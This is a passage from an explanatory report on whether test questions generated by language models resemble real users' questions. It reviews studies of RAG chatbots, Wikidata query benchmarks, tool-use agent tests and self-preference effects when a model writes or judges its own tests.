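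Wang and colleagues had seen a similar drop in 2015. Their program for querying a calendar was right on 74.4% of held-out paraphrases. They then asked crowd workers to make up calendar questions freely and collected 181 usable ones. The grammar could express only 52% of these. It lacked relative times, so it could not represent questions such as "What time is my next meeting?" On the questions it could express, the program's accuracy was 46.3%. If the program failed on all the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 24%. The workers were inventing questions for pay, so accuracy might be different on questions from actual calendar users.

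To remedy this, Herzig and Berant started from natural questions and had crowd workers pick the generated sentence with the same meaning. Programs trained on the resulting data reached 72.0% on GeoQuery and 69.2% on Scholar, and the crowd work cost $155 instead of $515. The method works only if the developer already has a supply of users' questions.

### Questions from searches, forums and logs

Real questions can be easier and simpler than generated ones, or harder and more elaborate. The formal queries behind the Google search questions in WikiWebQuestions average 2.6 clauses, compared with 7.1 for the generated questions in GrailQA. But *SPINACH* (Liu, Semnani and colleagues, 2024) collected 320 questions, whose queries average 8.9 clauses, from a forum where people ask for help querying Wikidata, a public database. One user wanted the academic family tree of the mathematician Leonhard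 Euler, including his doctoral students and three further generations of their students. A filter that discards questions about great-great-grandparents might well discard this real question too.

Which of these two groups the questions come from greatly affects the results. A program trained on the search questions had an F1 score (a 0 to 100 scale that penalises both missing and wrong answers) of 71.9 on new search questions and 7.1 on the forum questions. The forum questions are probably harder than those in Wikidata use generally, because people post there when they can't write a query themselves. The questions also aren't entirely the users' own, because Liu and colleagues wrote them afterwards to match the formal queries that the forum users had settled on.

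*The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026) offers the closest comparison with actual logs. Walter and Bast started from 3.5 million queries sent to Wikidata in 2017 and 2018 that earlier researchers had classified as coming from people. Anonymisation had removed details from these queries, so a language model repaired them and wrote a question for each. This produced 335,450 question-query pairs with 125,892 different query patterns. LC-QuAD 2.0, whose creators generated queries from templates and had crowd workers paraphrase them, has 30,152 queries but only 45 patterns.

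Walter and Bast trained one program on a combination of earlier datasets, including LC-QuAD 2.0, and another on the log-based questions. The table shows both programs' F1 scores.

| Training material | LC-QuAD 2.0 | Forum questions | Log-based questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier datasets | 73.3 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Log-based questions | 42.6 | 29.4 | 57.6 |

The forum column is the fairest comparison because neither program had trained on forum questions. A developer who relied on LC-QuAD 2.0 would have chosen the program that does much worse on those questions.

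LC-QuAD 2.0 may also have made the log-trained program look worse than it was. When a language model compared the two programs' queries and results without seeing the official answer, it rated the log-trained program's better on 36.1% of LC-QuAD questions and the other program's better on 30.9%, with ties on the rest. Walter and Bast conclude that programs score better on LC-QuAD if they have learned its conventions. They also found this pattern on WikiWebQuestions, whose questions come from real searches, so using real questions doesn't prevent the problem.

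The log comparison provides good evidence about what database users look for but none about how they would phrase it to a chatbot, because the people in the logs wrote formal queries and a model supplied the questions.

### Sampling tools instead of facts

Researchers now use the same procedure to test AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. For *TaskBench*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) built graphs whose points are tools, such as a file downloader or a video editor, and whose lines show which tool can follow which. They sampled a single tool, a chain or a branching structure and had GPT-4 write a user request that would need exactly those tools. The tester then knows which tools the agent should choose and in what order.

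In two of the three graphs, a line means that one tool's output has the right format for the next. The tools can therefore work together, but that doesn't mean anyone would want the combination. Similarly, a program can add publication years because they are numbers, whether or not anyone would want the sum. The third graph, for everyday services such as shopping, restricts the combinations even less. It has 40 tools and 1,560 lines, which is 40 × 39, so every tool can follow every other.

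Three experts rated the naturalness of 50 requests at 3.89 out of 5 on average. The average was 3.44 when GPT-4 saw the tools without the graph's links between them, and 2.18 when it chose the tools itself. The graph therefore seems to help, but the experts didn't rate any real requests for comparison.

The testers also decided how often each structure occurs. They sampled single tools, chains and branching structures in the ratio 3:7:8, so only one request in six needs a single tool. This choice can determine which model scores higher. With the multimedia tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 72.8 overall for choosing the right tools, and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, scored 60.6. On single-tool requests, however, Vicuna scored 66.6 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 53.6. If more than about 57% of real requests needed only one tool, Vicuna would probably have the higher overall score.

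TaskBench doesn't show whether that is the case, and no study has yet compared tool-graph requests with logs of what people ask agents to do. Tests of systems that search company documents sometimes lack a comparison with real use too. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion (2026)* tested a customer-support system on questions from a generator called Ragas. It describes the questions as resembling real support queries and cites the paper that introduced Ragas as evidence.

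## Do questions generated from documents resemble what people ask?

Customer-support systems of this kind often use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer from those passages. The model can therefore use documents that were not in its training data, such as a company's manuals or a passport office's web pages.

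Testers can make questions for such a system by picking a document at random, giving it to a language model, and asking for a question that the document answers. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most common approach when there is no log of real questions, and warns that the results may not reflect what users would ask. The paper's tool, DataMorgana, lets testers specify kinds of users and questions, and how often each should occur. Generating test questions is a well-established practice. For example, *LiveRAG* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) published 895 generated questions based on those used in a competition between RAG systems.

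Some generators also discard a question if a search engine doesn't return its source document near the top of the results. This removes faulty questions but also difficult ones, leaving the test with questions that search can already handle.

A model that writes questions from a document has already seen the answers. A real user, such as someone with a passport problem, hasn't, and may want to know something that no document covers.

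### A university chatbot

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik measured how generated questions differ from students' own questions for a chatbot that covers timetables, scholarships and procedures at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They used the default settings of Gemini Notebook, a Google tool for working with documents, to generate 1,851 questions from 165 web pages and PDF files. The chatbot had no users yet, so they surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know about their studies and collected 322 questions from 89 students.

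The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8. One generated question asked which administrative conditions students must meet to register for another semester. Students wrote questions such as "Session end date?" and "Timetable?" Real search queries also tended to be shorter than synthetic ones in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025).

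The topics differed too. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones, while internships accounted for 2.2% and 9.7%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two topic distributions was 0.203 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by only 0.016 bits, so the difference in set size doesn't explain the gap.

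The researchers could not identify a fixed page that answered 157 of the students' questions (49%), because these needed personal details or live data, or were too vague to match to a document. The remaining 165 questions drew on 53 pages, compared with 165 pages for the generated set. A smaller set of questions will usually draw on fewer pages, but the students' questions were also more concentrated, with the top three pages accounting for 44.4% of them, compared with 15.1% in the generated set.

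Kucia and Gawlik then measured *Hit@5*, the share of questions for which the first five search results include the right page. They tried embedding search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning, in two software packages. In one, they also tried *hybrid* search, which adds keyword matching.

| Search method | Hit@5, generated questions | Hit@5, student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
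| Embeddings (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Embeddings (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

All three did far worse on the students' questions. A developer with only the generated questions would have chosen hybrid search, which was the slowest and brought no gain for students. Keyword matching had no visible benefit, but the results don't show that it did harm. Kucia and Gawlik say the ranking reverses, but the difference between 0.545 and 0.527 is only three questions out of 165.

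The trivial system mentioned earlier, which always returned the five most requested pages, matched the best score on the students' questions, a Hit@5 of 0.545. It had an advantage, because choosing those pages required seeing the questions first. Even so, a Hit@5 of 0.545 is little evidence that a search method can match a student's question to the right page.

Scores fell in six of the seven largest topics that the two sets shared, so wrong topic proportions can't explain the whole drop, and the phrasing term from the earlier formula must also be large. The exception was class schedules, where students' broad keywords easily matched the main schedule page and the generator's elaborate questions often didn't.

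The study covers one faculty and one generator, and a tester could have asked that generator for shorter questions. The students wrote their questions for a survey, so these aren't quite organic prompts. Kucia and Gawlik suspect that survey fatigue made the questions shorter than messages to a chatbot would be, which would exaggerate the difference in length. Some of the failures may be harmless, because each question had only one official page and a search that found the same information elsewhere got no credit.

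### Encyclopedia queries

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) avoided the survey problem by using logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia, whose RAG system searches about 240,000 articles. They compared 1,000 logged queries with 1,000 questions that GPT-5.2 wrote from articles. Another model rewrote each generated question both as a short keyword phrase and as a natural question.

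They wanted to find out how often the system needs a resource-intensive extra step, in which a language model writes an imaginary answer and the system searches for passages that resemble it. Hybrid search found at least one document for 72.2% of the real queries, so by their rule only 27.8% needed the extra step. They contrast this with over 90% for generated questions, but the two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The 27.8% counts queries for which hybrid search found nothing, while the figure for generated questions appears to come from the share for which the system found something with a language model's help (93 to 95%). By the rule used for real queries, between 21% and 38% of the generated questions would need the extra step, depending on their style.

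A more useful comparison is between always taking the extra step and first trying searches that use fewer resources, then continuing only when they find nothing. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a query with no search results got a 1.

| Queries | Always | Only if cheaper searches fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.944 | 4.084 |
| Generated, original wording | 4.607 | 4.559 |
| Generated, keyword phrases | 4.610 | 4.471 |
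| Generated, natural questions | 4.610 | 4.620 |

The second policy was better for real users and cut the average waiting time by 31.8%. The generated keyword phrases were closest to the real queries in length, with a median of 6 words compared with 5.5, but they produced the largest lead for the wrong policy. The natural questions had a median of 14 words and produced the correct ranking by a small margin.

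Matching the length of real queries was therefore not enough to make generated queries realistic. Real users often name a subject that is likely to have its own encyclopedia article, such as "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy). A typical generated phrase, "impressionisme fransk maleri 1800-tal stil" (impressionism French painting 19th-century style), lists details that could match many articles.

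Keyword matching did help real users of this system. Hybrid search, which combines keyword matching with embedding search, found documents for 72.2% of their queries, compared with 62.6% for embedding search alone. Developers therefore can't correct a generated test by assuming it always overrates keyword matching.

### Words borrowed from the passage

There is good reason to expect some overrating, however, because a model often reuses words from the passage it is asking about. *FormBench* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) measured the effect on questions that Claude had written from patents for products such as cosmetics and adhesives. GPT-4o reworded 1,500 of the questions to share fewer words with their source passages. The shared portion of each question's vocabulary, with rarer words counting more, fell from 0.687 to 0.264.

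Each search method received a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the source passage appeared nearer the top of the results. After the questions were reworded, keyword search fell from 0.377 to 0.085, a loss of 77%, and dropped from third place to sixth. Six embedding models lost between 43% and 52%. Nobody checked whether the reworded questions kept their original meaning, so much of the loss common to all the methods may come from changes in meaning. The additional loss for keyword search is better evidence that words shared between the questions and their source passages had inflated its score.

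The reworded questions aren't necessarily more realistic, since a chemist would use some of the same technical terms as a patent. How much of a document's wording the questions should share depends on the users. Filice and colleagues let testers control this, so a question generated from a passage about the Amazon's "average discharge" can use that term or ask how much water runs through the river. But a tester without real questions would have to guess how often to choose each.

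Making the questions as varied as possible doesn't solve this problem. Filice and colleagues compared their generated questions with real questions that Wikipedia passages answer. The real questions repeated words and phrases more often but were less similar in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.016, compared with 0.052 for the generated ones. A tester who judged variety only by wording would have preferred the generated set, although real users asked about a wider range of things.

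### Knowing the answer before asking

A generated question can also include information that a person would learn only from the answer. Suppose a passport office's web page describes a "simplified renewal" for passports that expired less than a year ago. A model given the page may generate a question about who qualifies for simplified renewal, but someone with an expired passport probably doesn't know the scheme exists.

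Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in web searches in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*. They used 100 topics, each with a backstory explaining why someone needs information. In an earlier project, 263 crowd workers had read only the backstories and written 10,835 queries. The researchers had eight language models write another 77,004 queries under five prompts. Three contained only the backstory and instructions, and the other two added excerpts or key terms from relevant documents.

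The researchers split the queries into concepts and flagged a concept as *answer-side* if it was prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the backstory and from every worker's query. They also excluded generic words. In one backstory, a friend worries about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", using medical terms that the friend would probably learn from the results.

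Answer-side concepts made up 7.40% of all non-generic concepts and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. With a plain prompt and no documents, the share was still 6.84%, so the models wrote as if they had read a passage even when they hadn't seen one. Adding excerpts to the prompt raised the share to 8.02%, and adding key terms raised it to 10.16%. These two conditions are closer to how RAG questions are made, because the generator sees the document. Telling models to avoid unsupported terms reduced the share of queries with at least one answer-side concept from 33.5% to 20.7%.

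These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The workers' own rate is zero by definition, because a concept doesn't count if any worker used it. A larger group of workers would probably have used some of the flagged terms. Three people reviewed 220 flagged concepts and judged that only 45.5% would require research. Another 45.0% were things a searcher could already know, although Ma and colleagues argue that people would be unlikely to put them in a first query. The rest appeared in the backstory in a form the software had missed.

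Leaks make individual queries easier. When the researchers deleted the answer-side concepts from 14,755 queries, the average search score fell by 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than when they deleted the same number of other words. But the amount of leakage explained less than 2% of the variation in scores across all queries.

Whether the models' queries were easier overall depends on the measure. When documents that nobody had assessed counted as irrelevant, the models' queries from the plain prompt scored 0.161 and the workers' queries scored 0.203. On a measure designed to tolerate missing assessments, the models' queries scored 0.213 and the workers' scored 0.169. The models' queries found many more unassessed documents, so assessments built around human searches may not test generated queries fairly.

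Filtering worked better than instructions. For 99 of the 100 topics, Ma and colleagues could find a query with no answer-side concepts among the hundreds that the models had already written. But the filter needs many human queries on every topic, because it identifies leaks partly by checking which terms no person used. The crowd workers had supplied an average of 108 per topic, and a developer with that many would have much less need for generated ones.

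### Questions without an answer

A generator that starts from a passage never produces a question that the collection can't answer. In Warsaw, this left out the kind of question that made up nearly half of what students asked. Depending on the question, a chatbot's best response might be to ask what the student means, send them to the live timetable, or admit that it doesn't know.

Leaving out unanswerable questions can lead a developer to choose the wrong system. Suppose one chatbot always answers and gets 90% of answerable questions right. Another declines when it is unsure, so it gets only 85% of those right but correctly declines 80% of unanswerable ones. If the generated questions are all answerable, the first chatbot scores 5 percentage points higher. But if half of real questions are unanswerable, the first handles 45% of all real questions correctly and the second handles 82.5%.

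Filice and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of a comparison because it is too hard to guarantee that no document in a large collection contains the answer. One way around this is to delete the passages that support the answer to an answerable question, as *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) does with 400 questions from each of its datasets. The systems it tested still sometimes answered correctly, so deleting the passages doesn't guarantee that a question is unanswerable.

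*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead generates questions from recent articles outside the collection, often combined with passages from inside it. A language model then checks that the ten best-matching passages in the collection don't contain the answer. Four RAG systems gave fewer acceptable responses to these questions than to unanswerable questions from an earlier generator. The experiments compare the questions only with other test sets, not with unanswerable questions from users, so they don't test the title's claim that the questions are realistic. Many of the generated questions combine information from several passages, whereas an unanswerable question in Warsaw could be as short as "Timetable?" A system that learned to decline the generated questions could still guess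 at answers to short ones.

### Choosing between systems

Even if generated questions are too easy, they might still rank systems correctly. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested this on four datasets with about 100 human questions each. Two were public sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the other two came from internal chatbots at the software company Pega. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions and reference answers for each document collection.

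One experiment compared four systems that used the same answering model but retrieved text differently. One system used at most one passage, another at most five, and the other two at most ten. One of the ten-passage systems also accepted passages that matched the question poorly. The researchers ranked the systems on human and generated questions and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. The table shows the average across the four datasets for some of their measures.

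| What the measure compares | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Short word sequences shared with the reference answer, emphasising precision (BLEU) | 0.84 |
| Words shared with the reference answer, emphasising completeness (ROUGE) | 0.67 |
| Similarity in meaning to the reference answer | 0.67 |
| Whether relevant passages rank near the top of the results | 0.08 |

With four systems, a tau of 0.67 means that the two rankings order one pair differently. These are good results, but the task was fairly easy. Systems with more passages usually did better on both kinds of questions, and almost any test would show that one passage is too few.

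The 0.08 reflects a more specific problem. The top passage was usually enough to answer the generated questions, as expected when the generator writes each question from a single document. On most of the sets of human questions, the system with one passage did clearly worse. Generated questions can therefore help a developer decide whether to retrieve more text, but they may understate the benefit. If each additional passage costs money, the developer could retrieve too few.

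The other experiment kept retrieval fixed and compared five answering models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. Agreement was poor here. Tau was low or negative for several combinations of dataset and measure, and the high values followed no consistent pattern.

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific, which leaves less room for different valid answers. This matters more when the answering models differ in style than when one model writes all the answers. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions and reference answers that it wrote. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use a reference answer.

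The human questions weren't a perfect standard either. For one Pega dataset, an expert kept only relevant and sensible questions and wrote the reference answers by editing the chatbot's replies. Those answers might favour models that write like that chatbot. The experiment is still a strong reason not to choose an answering model using generated questions alone, but it doesn't show which model real users would have preferred.

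The good agreement on retrieval also doesn't necessarily apply to every decision about search. Van Elburg and colleagues varied how much text the system retrieved but kept the search method the same. In the Warsaw and Danish encyclopedia tests, which compared search methods, some generated questions favored a slower system that was no better for users.

### Testing coverage and accuracy

Failures on generated questions are often more informative than successes. If a search can't retrieve a page from a question that borrows the page's own words, it probably can't from a student's two-word question either. One OpenAI embedding model in *FormBench* scored 0.009 on the original questions and 0.006 after rewording, so a lack of shared words can't explain its failure.

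The passport office could therefore generate a few questions for every page and investigate each page that the search misses. Some questions will be faulty, but others will expose a document that is missing from the index or that the software has misread. Generated questions are spread evenly across pages, which makes them a poor model of demand but is useful here, because a log might contain no questions about a rarely used page.

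The office needs real questions to estimate how often the chatbot will succeed in use. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 before launch. With 100 answerable questions, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a drop of 30 points, but not to distinguish two search methods that differ by 2. If half the questions have no page to find, as in Warsaw, the margin for the other 50 grows to about 14 points. The office can still read the unanswerable questions and decide what the chatbot should say to each.

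## Are tests written by a language model easier, and do they favour their author?

When GPT-4o's questions ranked answering models badly, van Elburg and colleagues suspected that the questions were simpler than human ones and that GPT-4o had an advantage on them. An easier test raises every model's score, so failures look rarer than they are, but it may still put the models in the right order. A test that favours its author raises that model's score relative to the others, so it can lead to the wrong choice of model even if its overall difficulty is right. The passport office would risk both problems if it had Claude write questions and then used them to choose between Claude and Gemini.

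### Valid questions can still be easier

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests that crowd workers had written. One test, CondaQA, measures whether a model understands negation. Each question comes with a passage and three edited versions of it, one that rewords the negation, one that changes what it applies to, and one that removes it. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still use the guitar. An edited version lists the guitar among the losses, so the answer changes. The other test, DROP, requires counting, comparing or subtracting quantities in a passage.

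GPT-4-Turbo did poorly with the instructions written for crowd workers, so the researchers broke the task into steps, had the model write eight questions per passage, and kept the first that passed several automatic checks. One of the researchers then checked at least 100 questions per test against the original guidelines and found 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen language-processing researchers also compared generated questions with human-written ones and preferred the generated ones slightly more often.

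To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only the generated items that had passed the manual check and whose answers at least two of three hired annotators agreed on. The table shows accuracy on CondaQA and, for DROP, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Target model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
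| GPT-4-Turbo (the author) | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated versions. On DROP the gain was 17 to 24 points, yet the models stayed in the same order. The gains on CondaQA were smaller, but GPT-4o went from last place to first. We therefore can't tell from the size of a change in difficulty whether the models' ranking will change.

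The one exception to the general pattern was on a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires correct answers for all four versions of a passage. Llama fell from 51.2% to 36.4%, while the three OpenAI models gained 6 to 11 points. The percentages fit samples of only 43 and 44 questions, so Llama's fall amounts to six questions.

Gill and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers interpreted the guidelines loosely and added flourishes, while GPT-4-Turbo followed them closely. An inspector who compares items with the guidelines will tend to prefer GPT-4-Turbo's, even if the flourishes help make a question hard. Some of the gap on DROP probably also arose because the original crowd workers had to write questions that an older reading program couldn't answer, a condition that Gill and colleagues deliberately didn't impose on GPT-4-Turbo.

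### Writing the queries and judging the results

Search tests show a similar drop in difficulty. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and T5, a smaller language model, write search queries from randomly chosen passages. Professional assessors reviewed 97 queries and kept 31. The researchers then compared 31 search systems on these queries and on 51 real ones, with people judging which retrieved passages were relevant.

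Rahmani and colleagues found that all types of system scored higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, but the systems ranked similarly on both, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82. Systems built on GPT models gained no clear advantage from queries written by GPT-4, and T5-based systems gained none from queries written by T5. The rankings agreed just as well when GPT-4 instead of people judged the results for the synthetic queries, with a tau of 0.86. But tau fell to 0.16 under the simplest approach, which counted only the passage each query was generated from as relevant.

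The 2025 follow-up, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, used the same queries and examined more closely how scores change when GPT-4 judges relevance. GPT-4's relevance ratings were about 0.28 points higher than the human assessors' on a scale from 0 to 3. Its ratings also slightly favoured GPT-based systems, which gained 0.032 more from them than traditional systems did on a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant passages near the top of the results. On a second measure, the difference was 0.018, which could easily be due to chance.

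Both findings can be true because writing queries and judging results are separate steps. An easy query helps every system, but a judge decides which results earn credit and may give more of it to passages that a similar model would choose. The follow-up also reports, based on its plots, that GPT-based systems benefited from GPT-4's queries. This evidence is weaker because there were only 18 such queries and the statistical analysis didn't estimate that effect separately.

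### How large is the author's advantage?

A test favours the model that wrote it if that model's lead over other models is larger on that test than on tests it didn't write. A high score alone doesn't show this, because the test may be easier for every model. Suppose Model A scores 80% on its own test and 70% on Model B's, while Model B scores 60% on A's test and 50% on its own. A's test is 10 points easier for both models, and A leads by 20 points on both tests, so neither gains an advantage from being the author.

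Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured how much seven models benefited from taking tests they had written themselves. Each model wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test. They divided a model's accuracy on its own test by the average accuracy of a reference group, which largely removes the effect of difficulty, and subtracted the same ratio for a human-written test. The average difference was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference group averages 60%, an advantage of 0.103 is worth about 6 percentage points. The measure assumes that the human-written tests favour no model, but some models had probably seen them in training, which would hide part of those models' advantage and exaggerate the advantage of the others.

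*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of writing a test separately from the effect of judging it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo, and all three translated every text into English. The researchers ranked the translations from first to third. When an independent program scored them, a model placed 0.09 to 0.24 of a rank higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 of a rank, and every model ranked itself first.

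Xu and colleagues also tried general chat prompts and describe the advantage as near zero in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by about 0.2 of a rank in both languages, nearly the same as in Bemba. Testers who work in English can't assume the problem is absent.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger shift when it tested 21 models on spotting a deliberate flaw in one of two conversations. GPT-5.5 came second when it wrote the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models kept nearly the same order (a tau of 0.91), and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. The second set had only 107 usable pairs, but chance does not easily explain why the two models that wrote the conversations moved so far in the predicted direction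 while the others barely moved.

Other studies found little or no advantage. In *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), several model families wrote tasks for AI agents, and models did only 0.5 percentage points better on average on tasks from their own family. There were large exceptions, such as GLM-5.1, which solved 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. We can't tell from these two figures whether its family's tasks were easier for every model, but removing those tasks moved GLM-5.1 from second place to third and barely changed the overall ranking.

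*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compared models from the same family as the test's author with all other models on the same test, and found differences of −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini and 2.00 for Claude. It concludes that there is no family advantage, but this comparison can't separate an advantage from general ability. For example, a weak family that gained 5 points from writing the test might only draw level with the others. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* found no significant difference in how often models gave biased answers to questions written by their own family and to questions written by others.

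These results suggest that a model's advantage on a test it wrote is often small but can occasionally be large, and nobody can yet predict which models will have a large one. The ranking of the other models is much more reliable. The passport office could therefore use Claude's questions to compare Gemini with GPT, but shouldn't use them to compare either with Claude.

### Where the advantage comes from

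Yuan and colleagues tested three possible causes by giving each model control over only one part of a test.

| What the model supplied | Advantage in mathematics | Advantage in language |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The content of the questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The answer key for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

In the second row, OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the questions in place of human annotators. The three effects add up to more than their combined effect, so they must overlap, but the answer key clearly matters most.

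A faulty answer key makes a test easier for the model that wrote it and harder for other models, because the author is likely to repeat its mistakes when it takes the test. If the true renewal fee is $160 but the key lists $140, the author gets credit for answering $140, and a model that answers $160 loses a point. The bias-eliciting questions have no right answers, so they can't have a faulty key, which may be why they showed no family advantage.

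The smaller effect of content fits the idea that a model's questions draw on the same knowledge it uses to answer them. Models may also avoid writing items they can't handle. When Xu and colleagues asked models to write each text together with its translation, the texts were easier to translate than when the models wrote the text alone. For Gemini's texts in Bemba, the error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A tester can introduce the same bias by having a model answer its own questions several times and keeping only those it answers consistently.

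Familiar phrasing seems to matter most when a model writes repetitively. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts kept repeating the same short sequences of words, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. Xu and colleagues compared each model's 50 most varied texts with its 50 most repetitive ones. With varied texts, a model's advantage on its own writing shrank from 0.24 to 0.17 of a rank for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and disappeared for Claude.

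The position of the correct answer can also be a clue in multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models put the correct answer in some positions more often than others, which could help any target model that guesses the same positions. Shuffling the options removes this clue.

Having several models write the test is a more general remedy. Yuan and colleagues had models share topics, reword each other's questions and check each other's answers, which reduced the advantage in mathematics from 0.12 to 0.10. Pooling the tests then cut it to 0.02. Pooling works partly because each model writes only a fraction of the final test. A model outside the pool writes none of it, so it may still be at a slight disadvantage.

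### The same few questions

Repetition is a problem even when it favours no model, because a thousand similar questions reveal little more than a few would. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), 49% of human-written mathematics problems required a calculation, compared with 81% of model-written ones. Problems that required students to analyse something or connect ideas made up less than 1% each. The models' variety was also more superficial. Their comments on essays were 27 to 50% more alike than human comments, and 48 to 59% more alike once the researchers masked surface details.

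Testers often try to get more variety by raising the *sampling temperature*, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. If two possible next words have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. But this doesn't guarantee more varied ideas, because a model can word the same idea in many ways.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sampled answers to 100 open-ended requests at a temperature of 2, with a filter that removed very unlikely words to keep the text coherent. Still, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, so using more models to write a test may broaden it less than expected. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that neither a higher temperature nor instructions about what to avoid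 made models' stories much more varied.

*Personas*, descriptions of an imaginary user for the generator to imitate, are another common remedy, but there is little evidence about what they add. Tang and colleagues used seven types of user, including sceptical, misinformed and vague ones. The type of user barely changed how hard the conversations were to judge, whereas the type of flaw changed it a lot. The researchers wanted the personas to add variety, not difficulty, but didn't measure how much they added.

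*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. Most were repetitive, but some were novel, and the poems' variety approached that of human poets when the request was rare or unusual. This suggests that testers could get more varied prompts by giving the generator many specific and unusual situations instead of running one general instruction thousands of times. The passport office could take those situations from its own case files.

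### Filtering for hard questions

If generated questions are too easy, test makers can discard those that models answer correctly. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, drops multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 get right. Such filtering also raises the proportion of flawed questions, because a model can be marked wrong when a question is ambiguous or has an incorrect answer key.

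Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key. A strong model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly and is marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones. If a tester keeps only the questions marked wrong, the new test has 95 hard questions and 50 faulty ones, so 34% of it is faulty and a perfect model would score 66%. The problem grows as models improve. If the model had answered 98% of the 950 correctly, 72% of the new test would be faulty.

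Filtering also lowers the scores of the models that do the filtering. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test about architecture, generated 2,200 questions and set aside the 1,013 that at most two of four screening models answered correctly. Based on the published counts, the four models averaged 36% on those questions and at least 57% on the full set. Models that didn't screen the questions may lose less, because their mistakes didn't determine which questions were selected. A model that both writes and screens the questions could therefore end up at a disadvantage.

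Two studies offer direct evidence that faulty items are more common among the hardest ones. Tang and colleagues checked 120 conversation pairs by hand and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among the pairs that models found hardest. They therefore removed the hardest 5% from their test. In Kamiński and colleagues' agent test, 104 of the 750 tasks didn't match their recorded solutions. These tasks were 4.3 times as likely as the others to go unsolved by every model. Removing them raised every model's score by about six points but didn't change the ranking.

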